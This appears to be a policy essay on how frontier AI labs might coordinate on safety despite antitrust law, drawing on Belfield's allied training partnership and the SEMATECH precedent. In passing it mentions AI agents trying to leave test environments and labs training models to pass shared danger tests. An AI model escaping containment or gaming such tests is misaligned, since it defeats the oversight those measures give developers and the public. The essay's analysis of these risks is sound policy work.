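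Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, reported on 21 September, which claims that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could hurt their paying subscribers. Several of their chief executives had publicly called for a slower pace that month, but the plaintiffs will need more than that to show an agreement. The case may make company lawyers even more cautious about letting researchers from rival labs talk to each other.

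In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey, most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues more mildly that existing law leaves the labs more room than the debate suggests.

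Miller is probably right about joint testing and incident reports, which the labs could begin now and describe to the Justice Department in advance. They need an antitrust exemption mainly for delays, which also give the public the most reason for suspicion, since a cartel and a safety pact would both bring fewer products to market.

### Belfield's partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, allied governments and AI companies would pool their money and train the most advanced models at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more received more of the work and earlier deliveries. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and gradually absorb the companies' own projects. Allies would be consulted, but the United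 States would probably make the final decisions.

The incentive to join is access to advanced chips. American companies design the chips, but firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make them or the machines that produce them, so the partners together could decide who gets the chips. Belfield also expected rising costs to push companies into joining. In 2024 a leading training run cost between $10 million and $100 million. Belfield projected that this would reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and that the data centre would cost about ten times as much. Companies could still profit from the models.

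Belfield ranks this allied project against one run by private companies and one run by a single government. The allied project comes first on five of seven measures, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility.

That ranking looks right, mainly because the government would struggle to offer labs an inducement. Export controls let Washington refuse chips to foreign buyers, but an American lab can buy them at home without a licence. The government would have to restrict domestic sales before it could offer access as a reward. Labs have also kept raising private money. The partnership would require much more of its members than SEMATECH did. Chip makers shared some research and went on competing with their own products, whereas AI labs would be merging the work their businesses depend on. If the labs did agree, they would no longer need a pact to slow down, because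 they would be running a single project.

### Who gains from safety work

SEMATECH's members all wanted better machines, and each kept the profit from using them. AI safety work is different because most of the people it protects are not the lab's customers or shareholders. If a lab prevents a cyberattack on a hospital, the hospital gains far more than the lab does. Some safety work also slows a lab down, and no SEMATECH project was meant to slow its members.

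The best reply is that labs do gain from some safety work, and that sharing makes it cheaper. As a hypothetical example, a good set of tests for biological weapons risks might cost $30 million to build and be worth $10 million to each lab because it helps prevent accidents and lawsuits. No lab would build it alone, but if six labs split the cost, each would pay $5 million for a net gain of $5 million.

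Sharing does not help with delays in the same way. Suppose each lab loses $200 million by releasing a model two months later and again gains $10 million. Six labs that wait together lose $1.2 billion in total. They may recover some of these sales afterwards, and none loses customers to the other five, but labs outside the agreement can take customers from all six.

Security seems to suit a joint body best, because a lab whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable property and so has a selfish reason to want protection. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. That level should stop criminal gangs. A joint body could pay suppliers to develop safer hardware and test it once for everyone, as SEMATECH did with chip-making machines. Preventing distillation, in which rivals train models on a lab's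 outputs, also suits a joint body. Every member loses from distillation, and the rivals who gain are abroad, as the chip makers' rivals were in the 1980s.

A joint body could also adopt SEMATECH's practice of comparing factory performance anonymously. Labs might report how often their AI agents tried to leave a test environment, and see the other labs' figures without names. With only half a dozen members, though, each lab might guess which figures belonged to which lab.

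A lab could use a shared test of dangerous abilities to make its model more capable, or train the model to pass it. Shared tests would also do the most good if every developer used them, including those who had not paid. SEMATECH could reward its members with early access to new machines, but a safety body that kept its tests from outsiders would defeat its purpose, so there is a good argument for funding it with public money.

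### What the labs would join and what they would avoid

The kinds of safety work can be sorted by what a lab gains from doing them with its rivals:

| Safety work | What a lab gains or loses | Closest chip precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests and standards for auditors | Lower costs | SEMATECH |
| Protecting weights and detecting distillation | Keeps its lead | SEMATECH |
| Sharing incident reports | Learns from others but exposes its own failures | Mostly SEMATECH |
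| Reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety | Slower product research | U.S. Memories |
| Delaying releases or pausing training | Lost sales and perhaps a lost lead | U.S. Memories |

A lab that promises to delay its models takes the kind of risk that kept computer makers out of U.S. Memories. The lab is worse off in one respect, because labs that stay out of a pause can win its customers, while a computer maker that stayed out of U.S. Memories would at most have gotten slightly cheaper memory. If only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to wait, Meta and the Chinese labs could win their customers.

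The two groups are connected, since a common test does little good if a lab that fails it releases the model anyway. A joint body run by the labs will probably still concentrate on tests and standards, because those are easier to agree on. SEMATECH turned to its suppliers' machines for a similar reason, and this suited chip makers because they needed better machines. In AI, the same approach could produce excellent tests without delaying any models. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made a similar complaint to The Information about the new standards authority, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

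Congress could separately require labs to delay any model that fails an agreed test. No American lab could then gain by opting out, and labs would not need an antitrust exemption to comply, but the law would not cover Chinese labs.
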